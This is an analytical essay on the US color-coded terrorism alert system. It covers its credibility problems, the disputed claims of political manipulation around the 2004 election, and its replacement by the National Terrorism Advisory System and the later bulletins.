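Shapiro and Cohen see two ways to make an alert convincing. Officials can share specific information about the threat, or they can earn enough trust that people act on the alert alone.

In the model, specific information raises P(A|B) when the evidence is good and reduces N when it names a place or an industry. Israel relies on specific warnings. It issued 578 in 2005, and the news media report some of them so that people know where and when to be careful.

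Publishing details can expose an informer or an intercepted phone line. It also tells people elsewhere that they are probably safe, and terrorists can move to places where people have relaxed. Schneier wanted officials to give as many details as secrecy allowed. Details can also damage trust when people check them. According to Schneier, the administration lost respect when the public learned that the information behind the August 2004 alert was three years old.

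For these reasons, Shapiro and Cohen prefer to build trust through fair procedures. DHS would negotiate a list of measures in advance with states, cities and companies. The color alone would call only for cheap steps useful in any emergency, such as updating colleagues' phone numbers. The Homeland Security Council could then request specific measures for a region, such as escorts for certain hazardous shipments or twice as many guards at named plants. The parties would also agree on what intelligence would justify each measure, with stronger evidence required for more expensive ones. A company asked to take an expensive measure could then infer that the threat was serious without seeing the intelligence.

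The talks would also reveal conflicting plans. One major city intended to evacuate people into a neighboring state after a radioactive "dirty bomb" but had not told that state, whose plan for a red alert included closing highways. Another state planned to guard its bankruptcy courts at red because it expected an economic slump and angry farmers, a response that federal officials probably did not foresee when they raised the level.

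Negotiation would be expensive. Shapiro and Cohen think local governments never wrote the original protocols partly because they had to pay the full cost and got nothing in return. They would therefore start with the 46 most threatened urban areas and make participation a condition of federal grants. The talks would also reveal which threats worried the government and what evidence triggered an alert. They suggest holding the talks within existing exercise programs to limit these disclosures, and expect better compliance to outweigh the harm from whatever is still revealed.

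Under Shapiro and Cohen's proposal, a company would know the agreed standard of evidence but could not see whether the intelligence met it. States and companies would also pay for most of the measures, so Washington would lose little by asking for them too often. The plan does not include a reviewer with access to the secret evidence who could check each alert afterwards. Shapiro and Cohen accept that the paradox would remain, and claim only that fair procedures would help counter the loss of trust.

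Officials could also reduce the number of false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models people who revise their beliefs each time they are ordered to leave a building. It finds that more accurate threat detection can prevent much of the damage false alarms do, and that authorities do better to announce drills as drills. DHS tried something similar with its stricter standard of September 2003. By Shapiro and Cohen's formula, the rarity of alerts after January 2004 should have made a new national alert more informative, but officials never issued one.

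### What the model leaves out

In the formula, posting extra guards does not change the mayor's estimate of how likely an attack is, though Shapiro and Cohen discuss at length outside the formula how terrorists respond to protection. They argue that once enough similar targets in an area have added guards, the unguarded ones become more likely to be hit, which gives their owners a stronger reason to pay for guards. Until then, each owner has an incentive to save the money. An alert therefore has to convince a minimum number of owners before protection spreads, and a vague alert is unlikely to convince that many.

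In *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, Bakshi and Pinker (2018) model a government and a terrorist who respond to each other over time, while the public treats each warning that no attack follows as a false alarm. Even without political manipulation or incompetence, the model can produce long periods of continuous warning, or more attacks at lower warning levels. The long orange alert for commercial aviation resembles continuous warning, and the model suggests that a fixed color is not by itself a sign of bad faith. Bakshi and Pinker recommend separating public warnings from security deployments, whereas HSPD-3 tied them together for federal agencies.

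Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, unlike in Shapiro and Cohen's formula, an attacker can damage an expert's credibility by waiting after each warning. But an expert who knows this has less reason to exaggerate, because he would lose his audience after too many false alarms. On balance, this can leave both the expert and the people he warns better off. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows how DHS officials behaved.

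An attacker can also create false alarms deliberately. Washington Examiner's *Terrorist Feint* points out that fake threats frighten people at first and make them less watchful later. A government that publishes its reasons for raising the alert level might make threats easier to fake, which is another drawback of agreeing on explicit standards in advance.

The formula also leaves out blame. A mayor may lose her job if she ignores an alert and an attack follows, but adding patrols for a false alarm costs her city only some overtime pay. She might therefore comply with an alert she hardly believes, and the formula would underestimate her response.

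### Lost belief or less effort

Shapiro and Cohen's main evidence for falling trust is that local officials did less in response to later alerts, but officials could have had other reasons for doing less. Phoenix and Utah cut back after the first alert, as the model predicts, but Utah also complained that the alerts lacked detail, which could have led it to cut back even if it trusted Washington completely. Shapiro and Cohen blame a lack of money as well as falling trust, since the federal government reimbursed only part of the cost, and only for places that held certain grants. The decline also began early. The Gilmore Commission, a panel that advised Congress on terrorism, called the system "largely marginalized" in December 2003, days before the fifth national alert.

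The stock market provides the most direct test of whether people believed the alerts. *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Perceived Threat of Terrorist Attacks* reports that investors expected larger swings in share prices when the government raised the threat level, but that this reaction steadily weakened. Investors did not have to pay guards or work extra shifts, so fatigue or tight budgets cannot easily explain the change. The finding supports Shapiro and Cohen, with some reservations. There were few alerts to study, and those of February and March 2003 came just before and during the start of the Iraq war, when investors had other reasons to be nervous. Investors may also have learned that alerts did little harm to business, while still believing that an attack was possible.

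Evidence from Ukraine shows that people can stop responding to alerts without learning that they are unreliable. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track people's movements after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. At first people hurried to shelter, but by the summer of 2022 they moved much less. Neither learning to discount false alarms nor finding shelter underground or at home explained the decline. The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was the likely cause, and estimate that a sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15 percent of the civilian casualties in the later months.

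Americans under the color code heard far fewer alerts and faced far less danger, so this kind of exhaustion probably affected few people beyond police and guards on long shifts. Australia is a closer comparison, since it also had a public alert scale and few attacks. Australians had grown used to the threat. Stevens and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2010, they became slightly more likely to expect a terrorist attack in their country but less worried about it themselves.

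The 2009 American task force also treated these as separate problems. It wrote that the public was at best indifferent to the system, and that at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence". Fair procedures might restore the trust of a police chief who thinks the alerts are invented, but they would do little for one who believes the alerts and has run out of overtime money. The second chief would need shorter alerts or federal funds.

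## Whether politics moved the color

Some people discounted the alerts because they thought the government raised the level to help President Bush. That suspicion combined three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that alerts made Bush more popular, that many Americans believed officials were manipulating the level, and that officials were in fact doing so. An alert issued in good faith might still have helped Bush, and officials could have tried to use alerts to help him without succeeding.

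### Whether alerts made Bush more popular

The best-known evidence comes from Robb Willer, then a doctoral student in sociology at Cornell University. In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), he compared warnings reported in the Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup polls on Bush's performance. The comparison covered 26 occasions when a federal agency reported an increased threat and 131 polls, according to the Associated Press report in The New York Sun's *Election Desk*. On average, Bush's approval rose by 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning.

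To separate the effect of warnings from that of other events, Willer controlled for September 11, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the capture of Saddam Hussein and the Abu Ghraib prison photographs, according to The Raw Prawn (2004), a blog that went through his statistics. He also included Bush's approval in the previous four polls, so that he was measuring changes in approval rather than its level. With these controls, he found that approval increased in the week after a warning, and chance alone would produce an increase that large less than one time in a hundred. Older warnings had no detectable effect, and he could not establish how long the increase lasted.

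He also found that approval of Bush's handling of the economy rose after warnings, which would suggest that fear improved people's overall opinion of the president. This result was weaker and only marginally significant. Shapiro and Cohen write that Willer controlled for the state of the economy, but neither The Raw Prawn's list nor the account in another blog, Southerly Buster (2004), includes such a control. If he left it out, good economic news that happened to follow a warning could explain some of the rise.

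Willer's study is mostly about warnings in general. Officials raised the national color only five times in his period, so the color stayed the same after at least 21 of his 26 warnings. Shapiro and Cohen also report that Bush's approval rose by an average of 3 percent after officials raised the color, but this average can cover only a few cases.

Davis and Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, reached a different conclusion in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (2004). They used telephone surveys that were under way when a warning came, and compared people interviewed up to the day of the warning with people interviewed in the following six days. Concern about another attack rose after five of the six warnings they could test. In the pooled surveys, which excluded the alert before the Iraq war, concern rose by about five points and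 returned to its earlier level within a week.

Bush's approval rating rose clearly after only one of the six alerts, the orange alert of March 17, 2003. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq that same day, and the invasion began two days later, so the war is a much more likely cause of the rise than the alert.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Each Michigan survey reached 950 to 1,000 people over four to six weeks, or perhaps 170 in any six days. Five such periods would give about 850 people, and a percentage from a sample that size has a margin of error of more than three points. Davis and Silver therefore had enough interviews to rule out a large rise, but could have missed one as small as Willer's.

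They also found that the link between fear of terrorism and support for Bush had reversed. In their national survey of late 2001 and early 2002, 93 percent of people who were very concerned about terrorism approved of Bush, compared with 76 percent of those who were not concerned at all. In Michigan in the spring of 2004, the figures were 29 and 59 percent. The two surveys worded the approval question differently, so only the direction of the link can be compared, not the approval levels. By 2004, reminders of terrorism may have made many voters think of the Iraq war.

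A 2009 opinion article in The Washington Times went further, arguing that alerts had, if anything, hurt Bush. It compared polls from before and after five orange alerts, and his approval fell each time, usually by one to five points. But the article omitted the March 2003 alert, when his approval rose sharply. His ratings were also falling for much of this period, so polls would tend to show a drop after an alert even if the alert had slowed the decline. Many of the changes were also within normal polling error.

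Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who hears about a threat. The political scientists Merolla and Zechmeister found that people exposed to a terrorist threat blamed Bush less for policy failures such as the faulty intelligence on Iraq, according to Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes, says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009). Willer later got a different result. In *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates* (2008), he and Adams showed about half of 1,282 Americans a news article about an imminent al Qaeda attack. The article made readers more concerned about homeland security but did not change which candidate they preferred overall, and it made moderates less likely to support John McCain, the Republican. Because McCain was not the president, the experiment tested whether fear helped the candidate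 of the president's party rather than a leader in office.

Warnings probably raised Bush's approval slightly and briefly in the first years after September 11, and had little or no effect by 2004. Warnings could raise approval without a change of color. Mother Jones' *Bush Raises Terrorism Fear Factor* (2006) reports that approval of his handling of terrorism rose from 50 to 57 percent between June and July 2004, after television had covered more of his remarks on the subject. The national level was yellow throughout.

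### How many people suspected manipulation

By the summer of 2004, officials had given skeptics several reasons to suspect that politics influenced the terrorism warnings. On May 26 Ashcroft warned that al Qaeda was almost ready to attack, but two days later he and Ridge issued a joint statement that made the threat seem less urgent. Davis and Silver note that nearly a month after the warning, the FBI had not begun the interviews with Middle Easterners that it had announced. On July 1 Ashcroft said that plans for an attack were 75 to 90 percent complete, and a week later Ridge said al Qaeda wanted to disrupt the democratic process. The level stayed at yellow throughout, which hardly suggests a plan to use the color to win votes, but some journalists asked whether Ashcroft was playing politics.

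On August 1, three days after John Kerry accepted the Democratic nomination for president, Ridge raised the financial sector to orange. Howard Dean, who had lost the nomination to Kerry, told CNN the same day that Bush played terrorism as a "trump card" whenever something went badly for him. He said it was "impossible to know how much of this is real" and how much was politics, and that he suspected some of both.

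In a poll that Time reported on August 6, 38 percent of likely voters thought the alerts might be used for political reasons. In a Fox News/Opinion Dynamics poll taken on August 3 and 4, 40 percent thought rises in the level were wholly or partly political. Believing that officials might misuse alerts is a weaker charge than believing that they do, so the two results are not quite comparable.

Shapiro and Cohen treat these figures as a sign of deep mistrust, but they give no breakdown by party and may overstate the damage. In a close election year, a large share of the 40 percent may have already opposed Bush and distrusted most of what his administration said. Still, distrust from two in five people is a lot for a warning system that depended on voluntary cooperation. Kerry promised to abolish the system if he won.

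### The dispute over August 2004

The administration denied any political motive. "We don't do politics in the Department of Homeland Security," Ridge said. His evidence came from Pakistan, where officials had obtained computer files belonging to Mohammed Naeem Noor Khan, who they believed was a rising figure in al Qaeda. The files held more than 500 photographs of possible targets, with analyses of their weak points, according to TIME's *What Tom Ridge Actually Says In His New Book*. The targets included the New York Stock Exchange, Prudential Financial's headquarters in Newark, and the World Bank and International Monetary Fund in Washington.

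The files were three years old and predated September 11, which critics took as proof that the alert was a pretext. Ridge later wrote that he had expected people to dismiss the material as old, but that nobody in his department did. His view is reasonable, because Al Qaeda had spent years preparing attacks and the government had only learned of these plans in late July. If Ridge had waited until well after the convention and someone had bombed the stock exchange, he would have had no defense. The age of the files was a better argument that an attack was not imminent than that the alert was a pretext.

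The stronger evidence of politics is in Ridge's announcement of the alert. The White House had asked him to add three sentences that gave bank managers no information about the threat, including one that attributed the information to "the President's leadership in the war against terror". In his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, Ridge says he thought the lines were throwaway rhetoric at the time, but that he should have left them out and apologized to the White House afterwards. He would not second-guess the motive behind the request, but called his own part in it wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did the Bush White House slant terror alerts to defeat John Kerry* (2009).

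Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, confirmed that she had proposed the praise for Bush after Ridge previewed his speech to her. "It wasn't an order," she said. TIME saw this as more an admission than a denial, because she had no political role and had still wanted the praise in an election-year threat announcement. The White House therefore used the announcement to promote the president, but that does not show that it chose the color or the date for the same reason. The files adequately explain both.

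### Making room for the Iraq war

There is better evidence that officials once changed the color for a reason other than the threat. On February 27, 2003, they lowered the national level from orange to yellow, saying publicly that the danger associated with the Hajj had passed. An unnamed administration official gave the New York Times another reason, which Shapiro and Cohen quote. The administration expected to raise the level when war with Iraq began, and if the country was already at orange it might "have to go to red alert", which would mean closing public facilities and "could create a real panic".

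Eighteen days later the level returned to orange, as the official had predicted. Shapiro and Cohen call the episode the first publicized case of "non-threat-related gerrymandering" of the system.

One anonymous official may not have spoken for everyone involved in the decision, and the end of the Hajj may also have mattered. Lowering the level was a bureaucratic kind of manipulation, meant to avoid the expensive measures that HSPD-3 listed for red, and no one stood to gain votes from it. The scale itself had created the problem, because in practice officials used only two of its levels for the whole country. Once they had used orange for one threat, they could indicate a larger one only with red.

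If the official's account was right and the threat had not really fallen, states and cities relaxed security for eighteen days because Washington wanted room to raise the alert level later. A critic could object to that without suspecting Bush of electioneering.

### The weekend before the 2004 election

Ridge began to describe disagreements over the threat level soon after he left office. "There were times when some people were really aggressive about raising it," he said in May 2005, and his department would answer, "For that?"

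Shapiro and Cohen take this as tacit confirmation that political pressure had influenced decisions. They argue that a more favorable reading would have to assume that the secretary of homeland security lacked intelligence that other officials had seen. But Ridge's memoir supports that assumption. He complains that the FBI did not keep him informed and that he was never invited to National Security Council meetings, according to ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level*. Officials with the same intelligence can also disagree about how serious it is. His 2005 remark shows that some colleagues wanted to raise the level on evidence he thought weak, but it does not give their reasons.

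On October 29, 2004, four days before the presidential election, Osama bin Laden released a videotape criticizing Bush. The next day, the senior officials who advised on the threat level held a conference call. According to Ridge's memoir, Ashcroft strongly urged raising the level to orange and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported him, but nobody in Ridge's own department did. "I wondered, 'Is this about security or politics?'" Ridge writes. He adds that later analysis had shown a significant increase in Bush's approval after the level went up.

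Ridge thought the tape was a poor reason for an alert. Bin Laden had released nearly 20 since September 11, and nothing in this one suggested an imminent attack. It also fell well short of the department's stricter standard of September 2003. The call ended without agreement. Ridge writes that one of his deputies, Susan Neely, then phoned Dan Bartlett, the White House communications director, who was flying to a campaign event with Bush, and told him the department was opposed. Bartlett said he would speak to the president, and by the next day the idea had been dropped.

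Reporters first learned of the accusation from a publicity release by Ridge's publisher, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ridge alleges pressure on terror alert* (2009). The people he named rejected it, according to a New York Times article reposted in Winter Parking's *Bush Official, in Book, Tells of Pressure on ’04 Vote* (2009). Rumsfeld's spokesman called the publisher's storyline "nonsense" meant to sell books. Mark Corallo, who had been Ashcroft's spokesman, said it "didn't happen." Townsend said there had been "a fulsome debate" about the level, but that politics was never a factor in it.

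Senior officials probably did argue over raising the level, since Townsend agreed with Ridge that they had and she had no reason to help him. The two disagree about motive, and on that point Ridge offers only a question that occurred to him during the call. The *Politico* article that reported the denials quoted former officials who were surprised by his claim. Allison, in *Politico ignored Ridge's 2005 comments about needlessly raising terror alert level*, objected that he had said something similar four years earlier. But in 2005 Ridge had spoken of weak grounds for an alert, not of elections.

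Ridge soon retreated. "I was never pressured," he told USA Today, and on television he said people were "hyperventilating" about the passage, as Salon (2009) reported. The Associated Press noted that he had not withdrawn what he wrote. In a radio interview with The Takeaway, he said he did not believe politics had motivated his colleagues to argue for orange. He also said that Secretary of State Colin Powell and FBI Director Robert Mueller had opposed the increase, a detail missing from the extracts that caused the uproar.

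It is not clear which version to believe. A publisher has an interest in a dramatic claim, and Ridge had reason to distance himself from an administration that had become unpopular. But he also had to live among former colleagues, which gave him a reason to soften the charge once it became news. At most, his evidence shows that two cabinet members wanted an alert on thin grounds just before an election, when it might have helped the president, and that they did not get it. They may have sincerely feared an attack. Terrorists had bombed trains in Madrid three days before Spain's election that March, and the governing party had lost.

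### Alerts and elections

If officials had used the color to win votes, alerts would probably have come shortly before elections. The table shows the number of days from the start of each orange alert to the next presidential or midterm election.

| Orange alert began | Scope | Days to the next federal election |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 10, 2002 | Whole country | 56 |
| Feb. 7, 2003 | Whole country | 634 |
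| Mar. 17, 2003 | Whole country | 596 |
| May 20, 2003 | Whole country | 532 |
| Dec. 21, 2003 | Whole country | 317 |
| Aug. 1, 2004 | Financial sector | 93 |
| July 7, 2005 | Mass transit | 488 |
| Aug. 10, 2006 | Commercial aviation | 89 |

Three of the eight alerts began in the 100 days before an election. Those periods made up 300 of the 1,701 days between the launch of the system and the election of November 2006. If the alerts had been timed at random, an average of about 1.4 would have begun in those periods, and three or more would have done so about 15 percent of the time. If officials had been twice as likely to raise the level before an election as at other times, the average would have been about 2.4. The two averages differ by only one alert, which is too little to tell whether officials timed alerts for political reasons.

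The 100-day limit also matters, because a 60-day limit would count only the alert of September 2002, which coincided with the first anniversary of the attacks. The alert of August 2006 followed arrests by British authorities. The strongest evidence against an electoral strategy is that officials did not raise the national level from February through December 2004, although Bush faced a close race and the public had heard repeated warnings.

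A blog timeline matched alerts to falls in Bush's approval ratings, but his ratings declined during most of those 30 months, so an alert on almost any date would have followed a fall. Alibi, a weekly newspaper, described the pattern as stark, saying that a new alert soon followed whenever his ratings declined. The blog's introduction said it was not claiming that all the alerts were political.

The Raw Prawn suggested that a better test would be to reverse Willer's method and see whether bad poll numbers predicted warnings. In his 2012 dissertation, *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, Whitaker did something close to this for the two and a half years after September 11. He found that warnings were more common when approval was lower, and that news coverage of the administration became more positive after each one. He concluded that strategic considerations had influenced the timing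 of the warnings.

This is the most systematic evidence of manipulation, but it has an innocent explanation. Approval peaked in late 2001 and then fell for most of the period. Over the same months the government built a warning system and a department to run it, which would have produced more warnings regardless of approval. Whitaker's own experiments also found that people's reactions to news of terrorist threats were unrelated to their approval of the president. If so, timing warnings to raise approval would not have worked, though officials might not have known that.

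### Why officials could not disprove the charge

When critics accused the government of manipulating the threat level, officials could only deny it. The intelligence was secret, and GAO had found that DHS did not document how it chose the color. Outsiders therefore could not tell who had asked for an alert, who had objected, or whether the request had come before or after the intelligence.

Officials disagreed about who had the final word. DHS staff told GAO that the president decided if the Homeland Security Council could not agree. Ridge wrote in his memoir, as quoted in PopMatters' *The Test of Our Times*, that "not even the president" could change the level alone. In his radio interview, Ridge first said that raising the level required a consensus of the cabinet members involved, then a few sentences later said that it required at least a majority. The directive gave the decision to the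 secretary. The disagreement of October 2004 ended the matter under Ridge's rules, but under GAO's account it should have gone to Bush, and Neely's call to Bartlett suggests that it may have. Oddly, the message went through the president's communications director, whose job was to manage how the public saw him, and a critic could reasonably have emphasized that.

Ridge defended the system by saying it had worked because no one or two people could force an increase. This seems right for the October call. But accepting the argument requires trust, since the public learned of the call only five years later, from a participant selling a book. The argument also doesn't address suspicions about alerts that officials did approve.

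A written record could have exposed inconsistency, even though a cabinet member who wanted to help Bush would not have said so in the minutes. Ridge's best argument against raising the level in October 2004 was that nearly 20 earlier tapes had come and gone. If officials had recorded how they responded to each one, an inspector with the right clearance could have checked whether Ashcroft and Rumsfeld were asking for an alert on evidence that had not justified one before. The review might have cleared them, and it could have stayed secret until after the election.

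## What replaced the colors

Several people who had run the color code took part in the review that ended it. Security Magazine's *DHS to Review Homeland Security Advisory System* reported that on July 14, 2009, Napolitano gave a task force 60 days to assess how well the system informed the public and prompted protective measures. The co-chairs were Frances Townsend, who had proposed the praise for Bush in the August 2004 announcement, and William Webster, a judge who had directed both the FBI and the CIA. Their 17 colleagues included two governors, two mayors, the president of the Navajo Nation and the founder of a group for September 11 families. The Associated Press (2009) noted that such a balanced group would give Napolitano political cover for any change.

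### The task force of 2009

The group heard from both Ridge and Chertoff and finished on September 15. Security Debrief, a website on security policy, reprinted the group's main findings. The members judged the system separately for two audiences that HSPD-3 had treated alike. They thought it had worked reasonably well for governments, emergency services and companies, especially once alerts named a sector or region, but they called its ability to give the public useful and credible information "poor".

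They also credited the system with detailed planning by thousands of agencies and firms, which is hard to reconcile with Shapiro and Cohen's account that the protocols were never written. Some of the planning may have happened after the period Shapiro and Cohen studied. But many members had run the system or planned around it in their jobs, so they were partly judging their own work. Their harsher verdict on public confidence is more persuasive, because they had no similar reason to exaggerate their criticism.

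Half the members thought a color was clear and powerful enough to keep as one element of an alert, and half thought the colors had lost too much credibility. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Townsend described a wider disagreement when she presented the report, saying the group was equally divided over keeping any graded scale. She stressed that the group was not proposing a finished alternative. The council, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary, approved the report unanimously.

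If Napolitano kept a scale of alert levels, the task force wanted it to have three, with "guarded" as the normal one. It proposed a 15-day limit on raised alerts as a "forcing mechanism," after which the level would automatically return to guarded. Officials who wanted to keep an alert in place would have to act and give reasons, whereas under the color code a level stayed the same until someone changed it.

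During the call, Harold Schaitberger, a council member who advised the department, was unsure of the threat level. He said he believed that New York, Washington and most big cities had been at permanent orange since September 11. Webster replied that most of the country was at yellow and that only aviation was at orange. Schaitberger may have been thinking of New York City's own level, which had been at orange when the national level was not.

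Many people outside the group wanted to go further. Grossman reports that 82 percent of commenters wanted to change the system and a significant number wanted to abolish it. Because the commenters chose to write in, the percentage is weak evidence of wider public opinion. The Defense Department commented that the system had no strengths, and the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo called it "less than worthless". Emergency services wanted a single system for all hazards, including natural disasters.

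The task force rejected both abolition and a merger. Grossman thinks Napolitano's stated wish to keep a terrorism warning system influenced the result. The law probably mattered too, since Webster told the council that Congress had required an alert system. DHS could redesign its warnings without a new law but could not stop issuing them.

To address trust directly, the group also proposed that DHS adopt written criteria for issuing alerts, with a protocol for consulting the White House, and that it tell the nation after each alert what had happened to the threat. GAO had reported the lack of a written procedure five years earlier. These accounts would also have given mayors some evidence about false alarms, which they otherwise had to guess at.

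### Why the change took until 2011

The review took two months, and replacing the system took another nineteen. Grossman attributes the delay mainly to a lack of interest among people in power. At Napolitano's confirmation hearing in January 2009, she and the senators said "border security" 17 times and never said "warning." Napolitano did not mention the color code in 135 public statements up to the end of June. The Senate's homeland security committee held 159 hearings over the next two years, none of them about public warnings. Juliette Kayyem, then an assistant secretary at DHS, told Grossman that the old system was a joke but mattered less than the economy.

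Grossman tests three explanations for why the system changed at all. One is that a new administration opens a brief opportunity for reform, in which case officials should have acted in early 2009 or not at all. Another is bureaucratic interest, which explains why DHS kept a system it controlled and added a new Counterterrorism Advisory Board to make decisions, a coordinator and a public website. But DHS could have protected its territory with a few repairs to the old scale. She therefore gives most of the credit to David Heyman, the assistant secretary for policy.

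The evidence for Heyman's role is fairly strong. In a 2004 report for two think tanks, he and James Carafano had called for replacing national alerts with regional alerts and warnings to particular industries, and the new system included both. Carafano later sat on the task force. But Grossman relies partly on an interview with Heyman, and her claim that the old system would probably have survived without him is a guess. Napolitano had appointed the task force and had said from the start that she wanted the most effective system possible.

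DHS finished its internal work in early 2010, and Grossman writes that reform slowed once the proposal reached the White House, so Heyman's efforts do not explain the delay either. Obama had merged the staffs of the Homeland Security Council and the National Security Council in May 2009, which left it unclear who would advise on threat levels. The attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 did not revive the debate. Napolitano received a formal proposal only in November 2010. That month, DHS still listed the task force's report on the web page that showed the old colors.

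Changing the system had been harder for the Bush administration. Chertoff had Hurricane Katrina and a disorganized department to deal with, and an overhaul would have meant criticizing a system his own president had created. Johndroe told Grossman that officials did not lower the level to blue because there were still plenty of threats, and a lower color would have given people a false sense of security. He compared lowering it to "spiking the ball in the end zone", a premature celebration. A new administration could end the yellow alert by abolishing the scale, without announcing that the country had become safer.

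### What an alert contains

Napolitano announced the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) on January 27, 2011, and put it into effect that April. DHS issues an NTAS alert only when it has information about a credible threat, so there is no standing threat level. An "elevated" alert means there is a credible terrorist threat against the United States. An "imminent" alert means the threat is credible, specific and impending.

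Suppose DHS learned from a reliable source that a group meant to bomb commuter trains in the Northeast. Under the color code, it could have put mass transit at orange, as it did in July 2005. Under the NTAS, it could issue an elevated alert that named the region and the kind of transport, described what the police were doing and suggested what passengers should do or look for. It could send the alert to transit police, to railway companies or to the public. The alert would carry an end date, two weeks away according to Grossman, and would expire then unless new information justified extending it. If the source later supplied a date and a station, DHS could raise the alert to imminent.

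Almost every feature answers a complaint about the color code, as the table shows.

| Feature of an NTAS alert | Fault it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No level when there is no alert | A yellow that never fell | Silence can mean safety or a decision not to publish |
| Levels that depend on the evidence | Words such as "high" with no threshold | "Credible" is still a private judgment |
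| Region, industry or type of transport | One color for the whole country | DHS can withhold these details to protect sources |
| Recommended steps | Advice to be vigilant and carry on | The steps depend on how much DHS can reveal |
| A chosen audience | The same word for guards and families | A limited alert can leak, as earlier ones did |
| A sunset date | Alerts that rose more easily than they fell | Officials can renew an alert |

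The two NTAS levels are based on the quality of the information about a threat, not on how much harm it could do. A well-sourced plan to attack one bus stop could therefore receive the same level as a well-sourced plan to release nerve gas. This matters less than under the color code, because the text of the alert can explain the difference. "Elevated," the name of the yellow level that Americans saw for most of nine years, now refers to an exceptional event.

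DHS was less thorough about procedure. Giving the decision to its own board removed the confusion of 2004, when Ashcroft and Ridge spoke separately about the same danger, but it did not help outsiders check an alert. The task force had requested an account of each threat, but DHS promised only to announce when an alert was extended or about to expire.

### An alert that DHS did not use

DHS set up a website, an email service and accounts on Facebook and Twitter for its alerts. When Grossman finished her thesis in May 2015, about 32,000 people followed the Facebook page and 23,000 followed the Twitter account, but DHS had never posted on either.

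Grossman counts more than 20 terrorist plots that the authorities stopped in the system's first year, and in 2014 White House officials warned publicly about the Islamic State without using the NTAS. Heyman told her that the lack of alerts was a sign of success, because DHS had become so good at passing threat information to the right people that it would rarely need a formal alert. Caryn Wagner, who had been in charge of intelligence at DHS, thought the new system was an improvement but attributed the lack of alerts to its designers, who "really didn't understand how intelligence worked".

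Wagner's criticism points to a problem with the definitions. If the authorities know who is planning an attack, where and when, they can usually watch the plotters and arrest them, and a public alert would warn the plotters too. If they know much less, the information may not count as credible and specific. Alerts therefore suit only a narrow set of cases, in which officials have good evidence of a plot but cannot find the plotters. The foiled plots that Grossman counts are weak evidence that DHS should have issued alerts, since in each case the police knew enough to make arrests. The Islamic State warnings of 2014 are better evidence, because officials clearly thought the public should hear something and chose another way to say it.

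### The bulletin

DHS changed the system after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, California, in late 2015. On December 16, Secretary Jeh Johnson announced a third product, the "bulletin", for describing general trends in terrorism. AFP wrote in a report published by Rappler that DHS had never issued an alert because the threat had never risen far enough. Johnson issued the first bulletin the same day, although he said there was no credible, specific threat, according to CBS News' *US Adds 'Bulletin' Category To Terror Alert System*. It was a one-page notice, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported, and it was to last six months, compared with the two weeks planned for an alert.

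Johnson called the bulletin an "intermediate" level, although it requires less evidence than either kind of alert. It was a return to the general warnings of 2001, with an end date added. DHS had a reasonable case for it, because officials were worried about people who radicalized themselves online and could strike without any advance sign that would justify an alert. The alternative was to say nothing through the official channel while discussing the danger at press conferences.

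The table lists bulletins whose timing DHS or the press has recorded. It is not a complete list.

| Issued | Period | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2015 | To June 16, 2016 | "Self-radicalized" attackers, after Paris and San Bernardino |
| June 15, 2016 | To November 15, 2016 | Homegrown extremists, after the attack in Orlando, Florida |
| January 2021 | Beginning of a series of seven by late 2022 | Issued under an acting secretary, David Pekoske |
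| June 2022 | To November 2022 | A "continued heightened threat environment" |
| Late 2022 | Replaced the June bulletin | Recent acts of targeted violence |
| June 22, 2025 | To September 22, 2025 | Possible retaliation for US strikes on Iran |

There were others between these dates. WSVN, a Miami television station, reported one about terrorists who might use armed drones against airliners.

For long periods, the bulletin resembled the old yellow alert level. Johnson released the second one a day before the first expired, according to Intelligence Community News' *Statement by DHS Secretary Johnson on the new NTAS Bulletin* (2016), so the country was under a bulletin for 335 days without a break. He wrote in the second bulletin that the basic assessment had not changed. The bulletin of late 2022 was the seventh since January 2021, according to Security Magazine, or about one every three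 or four months. It replaced a notice that was about to expire. In it, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said that the country "continues to face a heightened threat environment".

"Heightened" had the same defect as "elevated." It implied a comparison with a calmer time, and a reader who saw it in one bulletin after another could not tell whether the danger had grown. But the bulletins also explained which kinds of attack worried officials and how these had changed, which a color could not do. The early bulletins were mostly about people inspired by foreign groups. Later ones gave more attention to domestic extremists. Judicial Watch's *U.S. Terrorism Bulletin Warns of Domestic Extremist Violence Against Minorities* describes one about people who called for violence to stop migration.

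Bulletins also had an end date. Yellow stayed in place if DHS did nothing, but a bulletin lapsed unless DHS issued a new one, and sometimes it did not. The June 2025 bulletin expired on September 22, and DHS had still not replaced it five months later, even though the United States had gone to war with Iran again. The bulletin was therefore a standing notice in 2016, and probably for most of 2021 and 2022, but not throughout its history.

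### Silence in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger attack on Iran. DHS had issued a public bulletin after the strikes of June 2025, although it stated in the press release, DHS (2025), that it knew of no specific credible threat. This time it sent a notice only to the police. According to Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026), DHS wrote in the notice that a large physical attack was unlikely and that it expected minor cyberattacks in the short term. Police in New York, Washington, Los Angeles and Philadelphia announced extra security, and the New York and Washington departments said they knew of no credible threat.

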